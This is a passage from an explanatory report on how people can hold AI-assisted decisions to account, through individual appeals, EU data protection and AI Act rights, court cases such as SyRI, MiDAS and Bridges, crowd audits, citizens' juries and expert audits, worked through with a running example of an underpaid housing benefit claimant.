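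The formula also leaves out false accusations, so an account holder that declared every decision wrong would get full marks for detecting all 5,000 errors.

Deterrence is harder to deal with because it can make a good account holder look bad. If the agency expects an audit, it may test the model more carefully before using it. Suppose this halves wrong decisions to 2,500. The audit's average then falls from 300 corrections to 150, even though it has prevented 2,500 people from being underpaid. Counting corrections would therefore favour an auditor who deters no errors.

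Repairing the model matters for the same reason. Suppose the model makes 5,000 new errors every year for five years. Appeals correct 400 a year, or 2,000 of the 25,000, but leave the model unchanged. If the audit has its 6% chance of success each year, and a successful audit corrects that year's errors and fixes the model for good, audits would correct or prevent roughly 4,200 errors on average, more than twice as many as appeals. The ranking would change again if the agency learned from tribunal rulings and repaired the model itself.

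Finally, the formula treats account holders as if they worked separately. If they did, all three together would correct about 746 of the original 5,000 decisions on average, slightly fewer than the 781 found by adding their separate totals, because they would sometimes reach the same people. But one account holder often depends on another. Since audit offices usually rely on parliament for enforcement, the 0.5 chance that someone acts on the audit may depend more on politicians' interest than on the quality of the audit.

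Dependence can work in either direction. If successful appeals alerted the auditor and raised the chance of an audit from 0.2 to 0.6, the audit's average would triple to 900, and claimants would deserve some of the credit. If the agency quietly paid everyone who appealed, the auditor would have no rulings to read, and everyone who hadn't appealed would still be underpaid.

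## Can a person affected by an AI decision challenge it alone?

To recover the missing 150 euros a month on her own, the woman with the housing claim has to find out that a model was involved, get the reasons for its figure, file a complaint, persuade someone to review the case, and then receive the money. People drop out at every step, but most published figures cover only those who filed a complaint.

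### Finding out about the model

A letter announcing an agency's decision may show only an amount and an official's name. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, requires organisations to tell people about decisions that a machine makes alone, but the agency could reply that an official made this one. Article 26(11) of the EU's AI Act goes further, requiring organisations to tell people when a high-risk AI system makes or supports a decision about them (Stanciu, 2025). High-risk systems include many that employers, schools, border authorities and benefits agencies use.

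This duty doesn't apply yet. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the AI Omnibus, which postponed the main rules for such systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For systems already in use by that December date, public authorities may have until 2 August 2030, according to the amended text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, unless a system's design changes significantly. The benefits agency could therefore run its model for more than three years before it had to tell the claimant.

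### Getting the reasons

If she does suspect that a model was involved, EU law gives her several rights, though they cover different decisions.

| Right | What a person can do | Which decisions | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 15 | Get a copy of their data, and an explanation of the logic behind automated decisions | Data: any decision. Logic: mainly decisions a machine makes alone | Applies since 2018 |
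| GDPR Article 22 | Refuse a fully automated decision or, where the law allows one, ask for safeguards such as human review | Decisions a machine makes alone, with legal or similarly serious effects | Applies since 2018 |
| AI Act Article 85 | Complain to a regulator | Any suspected breach of the Act | Applies since 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act Article 86 | Get an explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | Decisions based on most kinds of high-risk system, with legal or similarly serious effects | Applies since 2 August 2026, but its effect before December 2027 is uncertain |

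The right to a copy of her personal data may be both her simplest and her most useful. She can request the copy no matter who or what made the decision, and the agency must normally answer within a month. The copy might show that the agency recorded a one-off payment as monthly income.

Busuioc pointed out that the GDPR makes it harder to get an explanation of a model if an official confirmed its result. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated the score and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

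The claimant could argue by analogy that the model made the real decision if officials almost always confirm its figures. But she would have to show how often they do, and only the agency knows that.

In February 2025 the court ruled on what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable account of how Dun & Bradstreet had used their data. The company could not simply provide a complex formula, but it might meet the requirement by explaining how different data would have changed the result. Such an explanation comes close to Stewart's proposed right to rerun a system, except that the company chooses which changes to describe. If the company claims trade secrecy, it must give the information to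 a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

Article 86 of the AI Act would suit the housing claim better because it also covers decisions that an official makes using a high-risk system's output. But it entitles her to an explanation, not a new decision (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 86*).

The Omnibus left the starting date of Article 86 unchanged but postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk. An agency could argue that until December 2027 there is no high-risk system for it to explain. A claimant could reply that lawmakers would have postponed Article 86 too if they had wanted that result. Until a court decides, people may have a right to an explanation sixteen months before anyone has to tell them that an AI system was used in a decision about them.

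### What Canada disclosed about its visa triage

Publishing information about a system doesn't necessarily help the people it affects. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines a system that Canada's immigration department uses to sort temporary visa applications. It compares the official documents with what applicants wrote on Reddit.

The system sorts applications by complexity and can approve an applicant's eligibility automatically, but only an officer can refuse a visa. The department published an impact assessment with 65 questions about risk, only nine of which asked for a written explanation. The assessment rated the system's overall impact as moderate and its effect on people's rights as "little to no impact". A peer review by Canada's National Research Council described the model as a decision tree, which reaches its result through a series of simple questions.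 The reviewers suggested trying more complex models, but the department kept the decision tree because it was easier to explain.

This is close to what Busuioc recommends for high-stakes decisions. Yet the assessment gave little detail about which facts the model uses or how it separates simple applications from complex ones. The department described bias tests, audit trails and records of when staff had overridden the system, but kept many of these documents unpublished. Officers do not see the sorting rules either. This keeps the system from influencing their judgement, but an officer who refuses a visa could not tell the applicant how the system had sorted the application.

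The researchers collected 3,227 posts from five immigration forums, and about 5% of them were about temporary visas. In these posts, applicants compared bank balances, property and family ties to work out what the department wanted. One user described a friend who needed a transit visa for a layover of about four hours. The friend had reported 1,500 Canadian dollars for the stay, but the officer refused him for insufficient finances, and he had no idea how much money would have been enough.

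Other applicants asked whether a US visa would speed up their case, or compared waiting times because they were planning around a job offer or a birth. The system can affect how long people wait, and a delay can harm them without giving them a refusal to appeal. Das and colleagues also note that advice from other applicants helps people with common circumstances more than those with unusual ones.

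The study shows that a system can satisfy expert reviewers while applicants still have to guess why their applications failed. It can't show that the algorithm treated anyone wrongly, because most of the Reddit users' questions were about officers' refusals and delays, not about the algorithm. Reddit users are also not typical applicants, and the posts don't reveal whether they had read the official documents.

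### Making the complaint

Anyone who suspects a breach of the AI Act can complain under Article 85 to the national authority that supervises AI systems. The authority must take complaints into account, but the Act does not promise the claimant a ruling on her payment. In some countries she may not know where to complain, because several member states missed the August 2025 deadline for appointing these authorities. They still had not done so by July 2026, according to *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, a guide from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum.

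The EU's AI Office instead handles enforcement for some systems, including those that are part of very large online platforms. It can investigate after a complaint and order a company to explain its system, but it doesn't have to do either. An ordinary benefits appeal, where one exists, is therefore a more direct way to recover the 150 euros.

Few Americans challenge a health insurer's decision, even when they have a clear right to. Insurers use AI to help review some requests for treatment, though the published figures do not separate those decisions from the rest. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), by the health research organisation KFF, covers individual plans on HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace. It counted about 85 million denied claims for treatment within insurers' own networks. For every 100,000 of these denials, patients appealed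 about 310, insurers reversed roughly 105, and patients took only about seven to an outside reviewer.

Many patients may have had nothing to gain from an appeal. A quarter of the reasons insurers gave for denials were administrative, such as duplicate claims or missing information, and only 5% concerned whether the treatment was medically necessary. But in a 2023 KFF survey, only 34% of people with Marketplace plans knew they could appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert.

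People are more likely to appeal when an insurer refuses to approve treatment in advance (a denial of "prior authorization"). KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) covers Medicare Advantage, the private version of the US public insurance programme for older and disabled people. Insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests, and patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals. A patient still waiting for treatment probably has a stronger motive to appeal than one disputing a bill, and a doctor who can help with the paperwork. The housing claimant also has a strong motive, but she may have nobody to help her appeal.

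### Getting a review and a remedy

People who do appeal often win. The newest insurance figures come from KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). For social media, the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports on appeals under the EU law that lets users challenge platforms' decisions about posts and accounts. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers one of the independent bodies that users can turn to outside the platforms.

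| Appeals | Period | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, advance approval | 2024 | 81% |
| Medicare Advantage, largest insurers, non-urgent requests | 2025 | 67% |
| Medicaid (public insurance for people on low incomes), largest private insurers, non-urgent requests | 2025 | 47% |
| HealthCare.gov, largest insurers, non-urgent requests | 2025 | 43% |
| HealthCare.gov, claims after treatment | 2024 | 34% |
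| Platforms' own review, EU | Two years to February 2026 | 30% |
| Independent dispute bodies, EU | First half of 2025 | 52% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, cases where it saw the content | April 2025 to March 2026 | 59% |

Medicare Advantage insurers may not have become less likely to reverse a refusal on appeal. The reported rate fell from 81% to 67%, but the 2025 figure leaves out smaller insurers and urgent requests. The rate varies greatly between companies. In 2025 Centene reversed more than 90% of appealed refusals, and Kaiser Permanente reversed 40%.

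What happens after a failed appeal may explain part of the gap between the three insurance programmes. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own refusal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, which does not happen in the other two programmes. The US health department's inspector general has suggested that this encourages insurers to check their refusals more carefully. The programmes also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove this. If the inspector general is right, a claimant's chances depend partly on an independent reviewer she may never need to contact.

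The platform figures show that a user can win an appeal without benefiting from it. Appeals Centre Europe asks the platform for the disputed content and may decide for the user by default if the platform does not send it within 30 days. Default decisions made up 72% of its roughly 10,300 decisions. If they count as wins, users won 88% of the time, but nobody reviewed whether the platform was right in those cases. The Centre's decisions are not binding, so a platform that sends nothing can lose the case and still keep the user's account suspended.

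Users whose accounts had been suspended did worst. They brought more than 5,000 eligible disputes, but the Centre received the content it needed and reached a decision in fewer than 150, siding with the user in 35% of those. People whose own posts a platform had removed won 52% of the cases where the Centre saw the content. The overall figure of 59% is higher because it includes many complaints about harmful posts that platforms had left up.

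Decisions took 65 days on average, and the Centre still doesn't get consistent information on whether platforms carry them out, though some do. In December 2025 a Czech photographer challenged Facebook's removal of an artistic nude photo, and Meta restored it in March 2026 after the Centre ruled for the photographer. A housing claimant who waited as long as the photographer would have to cover three more months of rent with too little money.

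### Successful appeals and the error rate

Insurers reverse 81% of the refusals people appeal, but the share of all refusals that are wrong may be different, because the people who appeal are not a random sample.

At 2024 rates, patients or doctors appeal 115 of every 1,000 refusals in Medicare Advantage, and insurers reverse 93 of those. Nobody challenges the other 885, so the appeals data can't show how many of the 1,000 refusals were mistakes. The number could be anywhere from 93 (9%), if every unchallenged refusal was correct, to 978 (98%), if every one was wrong.

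If people appeal a share *a* of decisions and win a share *r* of appeals, the error rate lies between *a* × *r* and *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*). For Marketplace claims after treatment, that range runs from 0.1% to 99.8%, so we can learn almost nothing from the appeals data about how often insurers are wrong.

Even this calculation assumes that the reviewers are always right and every reversal corrects a mistake. As KFF notes, the original request may have lacked documents that the patient's doctor supplied later. In that case, the insurer's first decision could have been reasonable given what it had seen.

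To narrow the range, someone has to check a random sample of refusals, including those that nobody appealed. The US health department's inspector general did this with 250 refusals of advance approval that large Medicare Advantage insurers issued during one week in June 2019. The inspector general's 2022 report estimated that 13% of such refusals were for requests that met Medicare's coverage rules. Across 2019, insurers reversed more than 80% of the refusals that people appealed. The true error rate therefore seems to have been far below the reversal rate, but with several million refusals, a 13% error rate would still have affected many people.

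### AI-written complaints

A chatbot can now draft the claimant's appeal in minutes, find the relevant rule and put her argument in official language. This eases one of the main burdens of a challenge, especially for people who write poorly or don't speak the agency's language well. KFF also expects AI tools to help patients and doctors appeal. There is still little good evidence on whether people who use these tools win more often, or how the extra appeals affect the bodies that receive them.

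So few people appeal now that even a small rise in the share who do could overload reviewers. If Marketplace patients appealed ten times as many denied claims as in 2024, they would still be challenging only about 3% of denials, but insurers would have to review 2.6 million appeals a year instead of about 263,000. Appeals Centre Europe has already seen growth on this scale, with nine times as many valid disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025. It attributes the growth to new kinds of dispute and to active user groups, not to AI. But the Centre already takes 65 days to decide a case, and it could struggle with another increase of that size.

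AI-written complaints may also take longer to check. In June 2025 England's High Court warned lawyers about court documents that cited non-existent cases, a known risk of using AI for legal research. An official who receives a fluent ten-page appeal has to check whether the rules it cites exist. Das and colleagues raise a related concern that visa applicants who guess at hidden criteria may present their circumstances strategically, which forces officers to check more and delays other people's applications. Chatbots would make it easier for applicants to do this.

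AI is therefore likely to bring in people who would never have complained and to lengthen the queue. But a chatbot can't tell the claimant how the agency's model treated her one-off payment unless the agency has disclosed it. If her main obstacle is missing evidence, a better letter will help only a little.

### Errors that affect everyone alike

By the six tests of feasibility, a person acting alone has the motive and usually a mandate to challenge the result, but has limited information and understanding. Complaining may be free, as it is at Appeals Centre Europe, but it takes time that people in difficulty may not have. The person may also lack independence, since someone who depends on an agency for next month's rent may hesitate to accuse it of a mistake.

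Appeals can correct individual decisions. In 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly reversed about 380,000 refusals after appeals. But appeals work best against mistakes that stand out, such as a wrong date of birth or a missing document. Suppose the housing model counts every one-off payment as regular income. Each claimant sees only her own letter, so she can't easily tell that others are affected, and the agency can truthfully tell her that it treated her like everyone else.

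Small errors are even harder to correct through individual appeals. If a rounding rule costs 100,000 claimants five euros a month each, together they lose half a million euros a month, but hardly any of them would spend an afternoon on an appeal over five euros.

Reviewers may also lack the authority to question the rule itself. Appeals Centre Europe mainly checks whether a platform followed its own policies, so it would usually leave a harsh but consistently applied policy in place. Even after a tribunal rejects a method of calculation, an agency may keep using it for everyone else, as happened with Robodebt, an automated debt-collection scheme in Australia.

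Individual complaints can still expose a general fault if someone compares them. Appeals Centre Europe had more than 1,400 cases in which platforms had left up posts that users had reported as hate speech, and it disagreed with the platforms in 70% of them. No single user could have found that pattern from their own complaint. Many of the cases came from organisations rather than individuals.

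## What can citizens achieve together, in court and outside it?

A claimants' association that receives fifty letters can spot a pattern that the woman with the housing claim can't see from her own case. If all fifty people received a one-off payment last year and all now get too little, the agency can hardly blame a mistake in one file. Organising also spreads the cost. If each of the 100,000 claimants who lose five euros a month to a rounding rule gave one euro, the money would pay for a statistician and several months of a lawyer's time. Unlike the woman, the association also doesn't depend on the agency for next month's rent.

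It still has no right to see the model. A court can order an agency to hand over documents, make officials answer questions, stop the use of a system or award damages. How much of this a court will do depends on the country and the kind of case. Times in the table run from the filing of the case unless otherwise noted.

| System | Who went to court | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SyRI, fraud detection (Netherlands) | Civil rights groups, a council of benefit claimants, two writers, a trade union federation | 2020: the law behind the system loses its force | 22 months |
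| COMPAS, reoffending scores (Wisconsin) | Eric Loomis, a convicted man | 2016: the sentence stands and the method stays secret | About 3 years from the sentence |
| Home-care hours (Arkansas) | Disabled people with free lawyers | 2018: a judge bars the algorithm | 16 months |
| MiDAS, fraud detection (Michigan) | People accused of benefit fraud | 2022: $20 million settlement | 7 years |
| Live facial recognition (South Wales) | Edward Bridges, backed by the campaign group Liberty | 2020: the police's use of it is unlawful | 2 years 8 months from the first scan |
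| BOSCO, electricity discounts (Spain) | Civio, a non-profit newsroom | 2025: the government must release the code | 7 years from the first request |
| Live facial recognition (London) | Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo, a campaigner | 2026: the police win | 2 years 2 months from Thompson's stop |

### When the method stays secret

SyRI linked data from several Dutch agencies, in up to 17 categories such as work, tax and housing, and produced a "risk report" on anyone who seemed worth investigating for fraud. The authorities could keep a report for two years without telling the person. The state told the court that SyRI only compared existing records using a simple decision tree, but refused to disclose the risk model, arguing that people would then change their behaviour to avoid detection.

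The refusal damaged the state's case. The Hague District Court (2020), in *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, said that it could not check the state's description and concluded that SyRI was not transparent or verifiable enough to justify the intrusion into people's private lives. According to the American Society of International Law (ASIL), the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty also helped the claimants by sending the court a brief that criticised SyRI as a threat to the human rights of the poorest.

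The court accepted that fraud was serious enough to justify a tool like SyRI in principle. It did not find that SyRI was inaccurate or establish whether it had wrongly flagged anyone, and the claimants won without seeing the model. The judgment protected people who had never heard of SyRI, which no individual appeal could have done. Privacy First, one of the claimants, says the state did not appeal. It also credits the lawsuit with persuading Rotterdam and other cities to stop using SyRI in 2019, before the ruling.

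Loomis, the defendant in the Wisconsin case about COMPAS, argued that he couldn't challenge the accuracy of his score because the calculation was secret. The state's Supreme Court replied that he could check the answers used to calculate it, and that the trial judge had other reasons for the sentence. The court left the calculation secret, but required future reports with COMPAS scores to warn judges about the secrecy and about doubts over how the tool treats minority defendants. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

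The Dutch court counted the secrecy against the state, while the Wisconsin court let the sentence stand despite it. The legal questions explain part of the difference. The Dutch claimants challenged a whole law, and the state had to show that its safeguards were adequate. Loomis challenged only his own sentence, which the judge could justify on other grounds. Organised groups may therefore do better when they challenge a system rather than a single result, but two cases from different legal traditions are not enough to establish this.

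### Getting care and money back

In Arkansas, Medicaid pays for carers who help disabled people at home. In 2016 the state began using an algorithm instead of nurses to decide the number of hours, and many people lost hours of care. Legal Aid of Arkansas, which represents poor clients for free, sued. The lawsuit revealed an error that no patient could have found from a letter. The software did not count cerebral palsy correctly, so it miscalculated the hours of hundreds of people, giving most of them too few.

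The judge who barred the algorithm in May 2018 did so for a different reason. The state had not given the public proper notice of the new method or a chance to comment on it. In principle, the state could have held a consultation and brought the same method back, though it later adopted a different one. Lawyers look for the argument most likely to win, which may have little to do with what went wrong in the calculation.

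Michigan used an automated system called MiDAS to accuse people of unemployment insurance fraud. The state later reviewed about 22,000 fraud findings that MiDAS had made without human involvement and found that 93% were wrong. By then the state's unemployment agency had demanded penalties of up to four times the benefit and seized people's wages and tax refunds. Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Public Services*, date the end of automated fraud assessments to 2015, the year the victims filed their class action.

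The damages took far longer. Michigan argued that the victims had sued too late and that they couldn't claim money for a breach of the state constitution. The state's Supreme Court rejected the second argument only in July 2022, and the settlement followed in October. The agency had refunded many people after its own review, but a family that lost its wages in 2014 could have waited eight years for compensation. Arkansas claimants got the algorithm in their case stopped in 16 months. Stopping a system is easier for a court than compensating everyone it harmed, because it doesn't require working out who lost what.

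### Facial recognition in two British cases

Live facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by with a police watchlist, and an officer decides whether to act on a match. South Wales Police may have scanned about 500,000 faces in 2017 and 2018. Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, was twice near the cameras in Cardiff. He was not on a watchlist, and the police did not dispute that their system had probably recorded his face.

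Bridges lost in 2019, but the Court of Appeal agreed with him on three of his five grounds in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). The police had no clear guidance on where to use facial recognition cameras or whom to put on a watchlist, and their data protection assessment was deficient. They had also failed to take reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, which the court held against them even though it had no clear evidence of bias. The ruling helps challengers who can't test a system themselves, since they may only need to show that the authority didn't test it either.

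Bridges received a declaration, which is a statement of the law that carries no damages or ban. The court also held that the police had used the technology proportionately, because it weighed the potentially great benefits to the whole public against a minor effect on Bridges alone.

Thompson, a Black community worker, had a more personal reason to sue. In February 2024 the Metropolitan Police's system in London matched him to a photo of his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers stopped him and threatened to arrest him when he would not give his fingerprints. He brought his case with Carlo, who runs the campaign group Big Brother Watch. The High Court of Justice dismissed it in April 2026 in *Thompson and Carlo v The Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (2026).

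By then the Metropolitan Police had adopted a policy with the criteria for watchlists and locations that South Wales had lacked, and the court distinguished the two cases on that basis. The earlier victory had made clear what a lawful policy needs, so a force that met those requirements could defend itself more easily. Clearer rules are a gain if they prevent careless use, but a lawful policy doesn't guarantee a correct match. The claim also covered only the policy from September 2024, seven months after officers stopped Thompson, so even a win would not have decided whether they had treated him lawfully.

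Expertise probably helped the claimants less than they had hoped. The court refused to admit a professor's reports because they covered how widely and how effectively the police used facial recognition, not whether the policy was lawful. Carlo had attended many deployments, but the court excluded or gave no weight to large parts of her evidence because she had written as an advocate. In this kind of case, called judicial review, judges decide whether a public body stayed within its powers, not whether its technology works.

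The claimants had also brought a narrow case. They did not argue that the policy was disproportionate or that the police had neglected their equality duty, an argument that had helped Bridges win. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, notes that this left significant questions unanswered. The ruling may not be final, since Starkey (2026), in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition*, reported that an appeal would follow.

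### Suing for information

Spain's BOSCO program checks whether a household qualifies for a discount on its electricity bill. Civio noticed that the program was refusing people entitled to the discount, and asked for the source code under Spain's transparency law. The government refused, as did the national transparency council, which cited intellectual property. A judge upheld the refusal and added public security and national defence as reasons, according to Civio's *Spanish court rejects opening code for automated public decisions* (2022). An appeal failed in 2024. The court relied on a government report warning, among other things, that people who knew the code could attack government systems and mine cryptocurrency, according to Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024).

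In September 2025, the Supreme Court ordered the government to release the code. It held that neither national security nor intellectual property automatically exempts a public algorithm from disclosure when it affects people's rights, as Civio's *This is the landmark ruling that sets a new standard* (2025) explains. The order gave Civio a way to look for more errors, but it did not restore any discounts. By then, a household that BOSCO wrongly refused in 2018 could have paid full price for seven winters.

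Later requests may be quicker. *Hidden automated decisions for social services* (Vink, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Civio was preparing to request algorithms used in social security and public employment services, and planned to cite the ruling against any administration that refused. Source code is most useful for software like BOSCO that applies written rules. To examine a model trained on data, an investigator would also need the trained model and test cases.

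A lawsuit can also bring out evidence before any judge rules. France's family benefits agency, CNAF, gives each claimant a suspicion score and uses it to choose whom to inspect. Its algorithm analyses data on more than 32 million people every month, according to SAF's *Algorithme discriminatoire de notation de la CNAF* (2026). In 2024, fifteen organisations challenged the algorithm before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, and ten more joined in January 2026. They argue that it breaks data protection law and discriminates.

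La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) reports that the coalition obtained an internal CNAF study from 2025 that recognised discriminatory effects, and gave it to the court. On 15 January 2026 CNAF published the source code of its current algorithm, after previously refusing to. The lawsuit probably played a part, since the written stage of the case was due to close at the end of that month. Five days after publishing the code, CNAF filed a brief that still defended keeping it secret, according to La Quadrature du Net. The coalition expected a public hearing in spring 2026 and wanted the French court to refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice, whose answer would bind other countries too.

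### What journalists add

Journalists have a motive to investigate, because a hidden fault in a public system is a good story, and they usually don't depend on the agency for money. They can also make a dull technical fault embarrassing, and Busuioc and Lodge would expect politicians to start asking questions then. But journalists have no power over the agency, so although Civio found errors in BOSCO early on, it still needed a court to get the code.

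Access to the code isn't always necessary. ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS, which Busuioc discusses, revealed more about the tool's errors than Loomis learned in court. The analysis worked because arrests leave public records. There is no comparable record of what a housing claimant should have received, so a journalist would have to collect claimants' files and recalculate the payments. A claimants' association could supply those files and reach an audience through the journalist's reporting.

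Publicity did not stop courts from using COMPAS, though. It has contributed to decisions to drop other systems. Redden and colleagues list critical media investigations as a factor in 24 of the 61 cancelled or paused projects they found, often alongside lawsuits or protest. Newspapers also choose stories that readers will care about, so a model that sends a family to court is more likely to be covered than a rounding rule.

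### Crowd audits

In a crowd audit, ordinary users look for harmful behaviour in a system. In 2020 Twitter users posted pictures suggesting that the site's automatic cropping favoured white faces over black ones. Twitter's own tests confirmed a difference, and in 2021 it stopped cropping most photos automatically. The users didn't need the code, because anyone could upload a picture and see the result. Claimants can't test a benefits model this way unless the agency lets them submit invented cases. Stewart's right to rerun a system would provide something close to that.

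In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) asked lay people to help with a much larger search for bias in AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. OpenAI's model GPT-5.4 played characters who differed by race, gender identity or political ideology, with 20 characters in each group. Every character chose between two actions in the same everyday scenario. The researchers measured bias as the difference between the highest and lowest group rates for an action. If, hypothetically, 18 of 20 women and 8 of 20 men switched on an outdoor siren when a stranger rang the doorbell, the gap would be 90% minus 40%, or 50 percentage points.

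The search covered 804 combinations of an activity with race, gender identity or ideology, and the atlas contains 506 cases with a statistically significant gap. These figures don't show how often agents are biased, because the researchers were looking for gaps, could generate a new scenario up to three times when one failed, and did not adjust their significance tests for the repeated attempts. But the gaps were not specific to one model. When the researchers reran 306 cases on Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, the groups came out in a similar order more than 92% of the time.

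Some of the patterns could affect accountability. Native American and Pacific Islander characters chose formal channels, such as an online booking system, less often than white, black and Asian characters did (40% against 57% across 20 cases). Alexander and colleagues point out that an agent leaves fewer records for a later appeal or complaint if it assumes its user prefers a phone call or text message. However, they tested role-play, not agents in real use.

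The researchers paid a crowd of 500 American adults to compare the 306 cases two at a time and pick the one that more deserved a review. They made 8,010 choices. People who saw the same pair agreed only 52.9% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. But there were enough choices to produce a collective ranking, in which 70 cases stood out as higher or lower priorities, compared with about 17 when the researchers shuffled the answers at random.

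Participants prioritized high-stakes decisions, such as those about health, and situations that many people face. They also picked out cases in which every character in a group did the same thing. The size of the gap affected their choices only for political ideology, so an auditor who sorted the cases by gap size would have produced a different list. One participant objected to a scenario about a visitors' tent at a fishing tournament because it made Native Americans seem less sociable than Hispanic people. An official list of high-risk uses would be unlikely to cover that concern.

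But participants often overlooked a stereotype if they believed it. When male characters called a caregiver more often than female ones, one participant thought the result must be wrong because "Women are more attentive to children's needs for sure". Non-binary characters repeatedly chose the more private option, and several participants found that natural. Participants gave cases about gender identity the lowest priority overall, even when every character in a group had made the same choice. Only 88 people gave usable explanations, which is too few to establish how common such oversights are. A low priority also doesn't prove that participants thought a case harmless, since they had to choose one case from each pair.

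The crowd also did less than a full audit, since participants only ranked cases that an AI model and the researchers had found. Alexander and colleagues recommend keeping dissenting views next to the ranking and recruiting people from the groups the cases portray. In the housing case, a general crowd might accept a low payment to single mothers as normal, while single mothers would ask how the agency had calculated it.

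### Citizens' panels and juries

A citizens' jury gives a small, mixed group of people time to question experts and discuss an issue before they reach a conclusion. Britain's data protection regulator and health researchers in Manchester held two juries on AI in 2019, each with 18 people chosen to reflect the wider population. Over five days, the juries heard from expert witnesses and compared AI systems that were accurate but hard to explain with less accurate systems that were easier to explain. Most jurors preferred accuracy for medical uses such as diagnosing strokes, but they put more weight on explanations for recruitment and criminal justice.

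The regulator drew on these results in guidance it published in 2020, which organisations have no legal duty to follow. In 2024 Belgium brought together 60 randomly selected people, who discussed the EU's approach to AI over three weekends and produced recommendations for policymakers. EU negotiators had already agreed on the content of the AI Act in December 2023.

By Bovens's definition, both exercises were participation rather than accountability, because neither examined a decision that an agency had already made and neither group could order changes. They suggest that lay people can handle a difficult trade-off when they have time and information, which partly answers Wang and colleagues' doubt about citizens' skills. But it is much easier to give time and information to 36 jurors than to everyone who receives a letter from a benefits agency.

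In *Beyond Individual Accountability*, Bogiatzis-Gibbons proposes a national citizens' assembly to decide the purposes for which AI is acceptable, and further bodies for particular sectors. Their decisions would be binding, because participation without power can become a way to dispose of people's concerns. Bogiatzis-Gibbons argues that AI systems settle political questions, such as which families count as risky, while experts and interest groups make most of the choices in technical committees. Holding someone to account afterwards comes too late for the people a system has already harmed, and it doesn't address whether a field such as child protection should use AI at all.

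A common objection is that citizens lack the knowledge for this. Bogiatzis-Gibbons replies that they would decide which values a system should serve and question what experts tell them about its effects, without having to choose accuracy measures or training data. Experts could still steer the discussion, so an assembly would need competing experts or a secretariat from several disciplines. This approach is plausible for a question such as whether software should ever select families for a fraud inspection, but less so for finding out why a model reduced 560 euros to 410.

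Time and money limit how often anyone can do this. Sixty people meeting over three weekends spend 360 days in total, and someone must also pay for staff, travel and experts. A government could do that for a few major questions but not for every model its agencies buy. Bogiatzis-Gibbons accepts this and wants only a limited number of such bodies, which means many systems would never come before one.

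Representation is harder, because a panel that mirrors the public may include hardly anyone the system affects. If 3% of adults received housing support, a random panel of 60 would include about two claimants on average, and about one panel in six would have none. Reserving seats for claimants would fix that, but someone would have to decide who counts as affected and who speaks for them. For a care home, Bogiatzis-Gibbons would include residents' representatives, staff, managers, carers at home and possibly the software companies, and would let excluded groups contest the choice. Children and some vulnerable adults would still depend on advocates, who have their own interests.

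An assembly would need legislation to gain binding powers, and parliaments may not want a rival. It would also rely on the government to carry out its decisions, much as an ombudsman relies on others for enforcement. Even a successful assembly would mainly set rules for the future. It could ban the agency from using the housing model, but the claimant would still have to go to a tribunal or court for the 150 euros a month she has already missed.

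## Can auditors, regulators and other experts enforce accountability?

Experts as account holders differ at least as much in power as in knowledge. Finding out why the housing model turned 560 euros into 410 takes someone who can test software, and a good data scientist might manage it in a few days. If she works for the software company, she sees what the company shows her and reports back to it, but if she works for the national audit office, the agency has to open its files.

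| Kind of expert | Source of power | What they can demand | What they can do about a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired auditor | A contract, usually with the organisation under audit | Whatever the client agrees to show | Tell the client, or refuse to sign off |
| State audit office | Law | Records and answers from public bodies | Publish it and recommend a remedy |
| Regulator | Law | Documents and testimony, often from companies too | Fine, sue or order changes |
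| Advisory ethics board | An invitation from the organisation | Whatever the organisation chooses to share | Advise against it, object in public or resign |

### The steps of an audit

An audit starts with a mandate, which determines what the auditor may examine. If it covers only the housing model, she won't learn that officials spend four minutes on each file. She then needs access. She could submit invented claims to establish that a one-off payment lowers the result, but she would need the agency's records to count the people affected. She also needs a standard, because she can't judge an error rate of 5% until someone has decided how many errors are too many. She then reports her findings, and somebody later has to check whether the agency repaired the model and paid people back.

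Lawmakers often leave several of these steps open. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) gives the example of New York City's law on hiring software. Its rules leave the auditor to work out how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The rules also don't specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring decision.

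That law, Local Law 144, took effect in July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), it made New York the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring algorithms. Researchers have since examined the audits and a state auditor the city's enforcement, so the evidence covers almost every step from mandate to follow-up.

### What a bias audit measures

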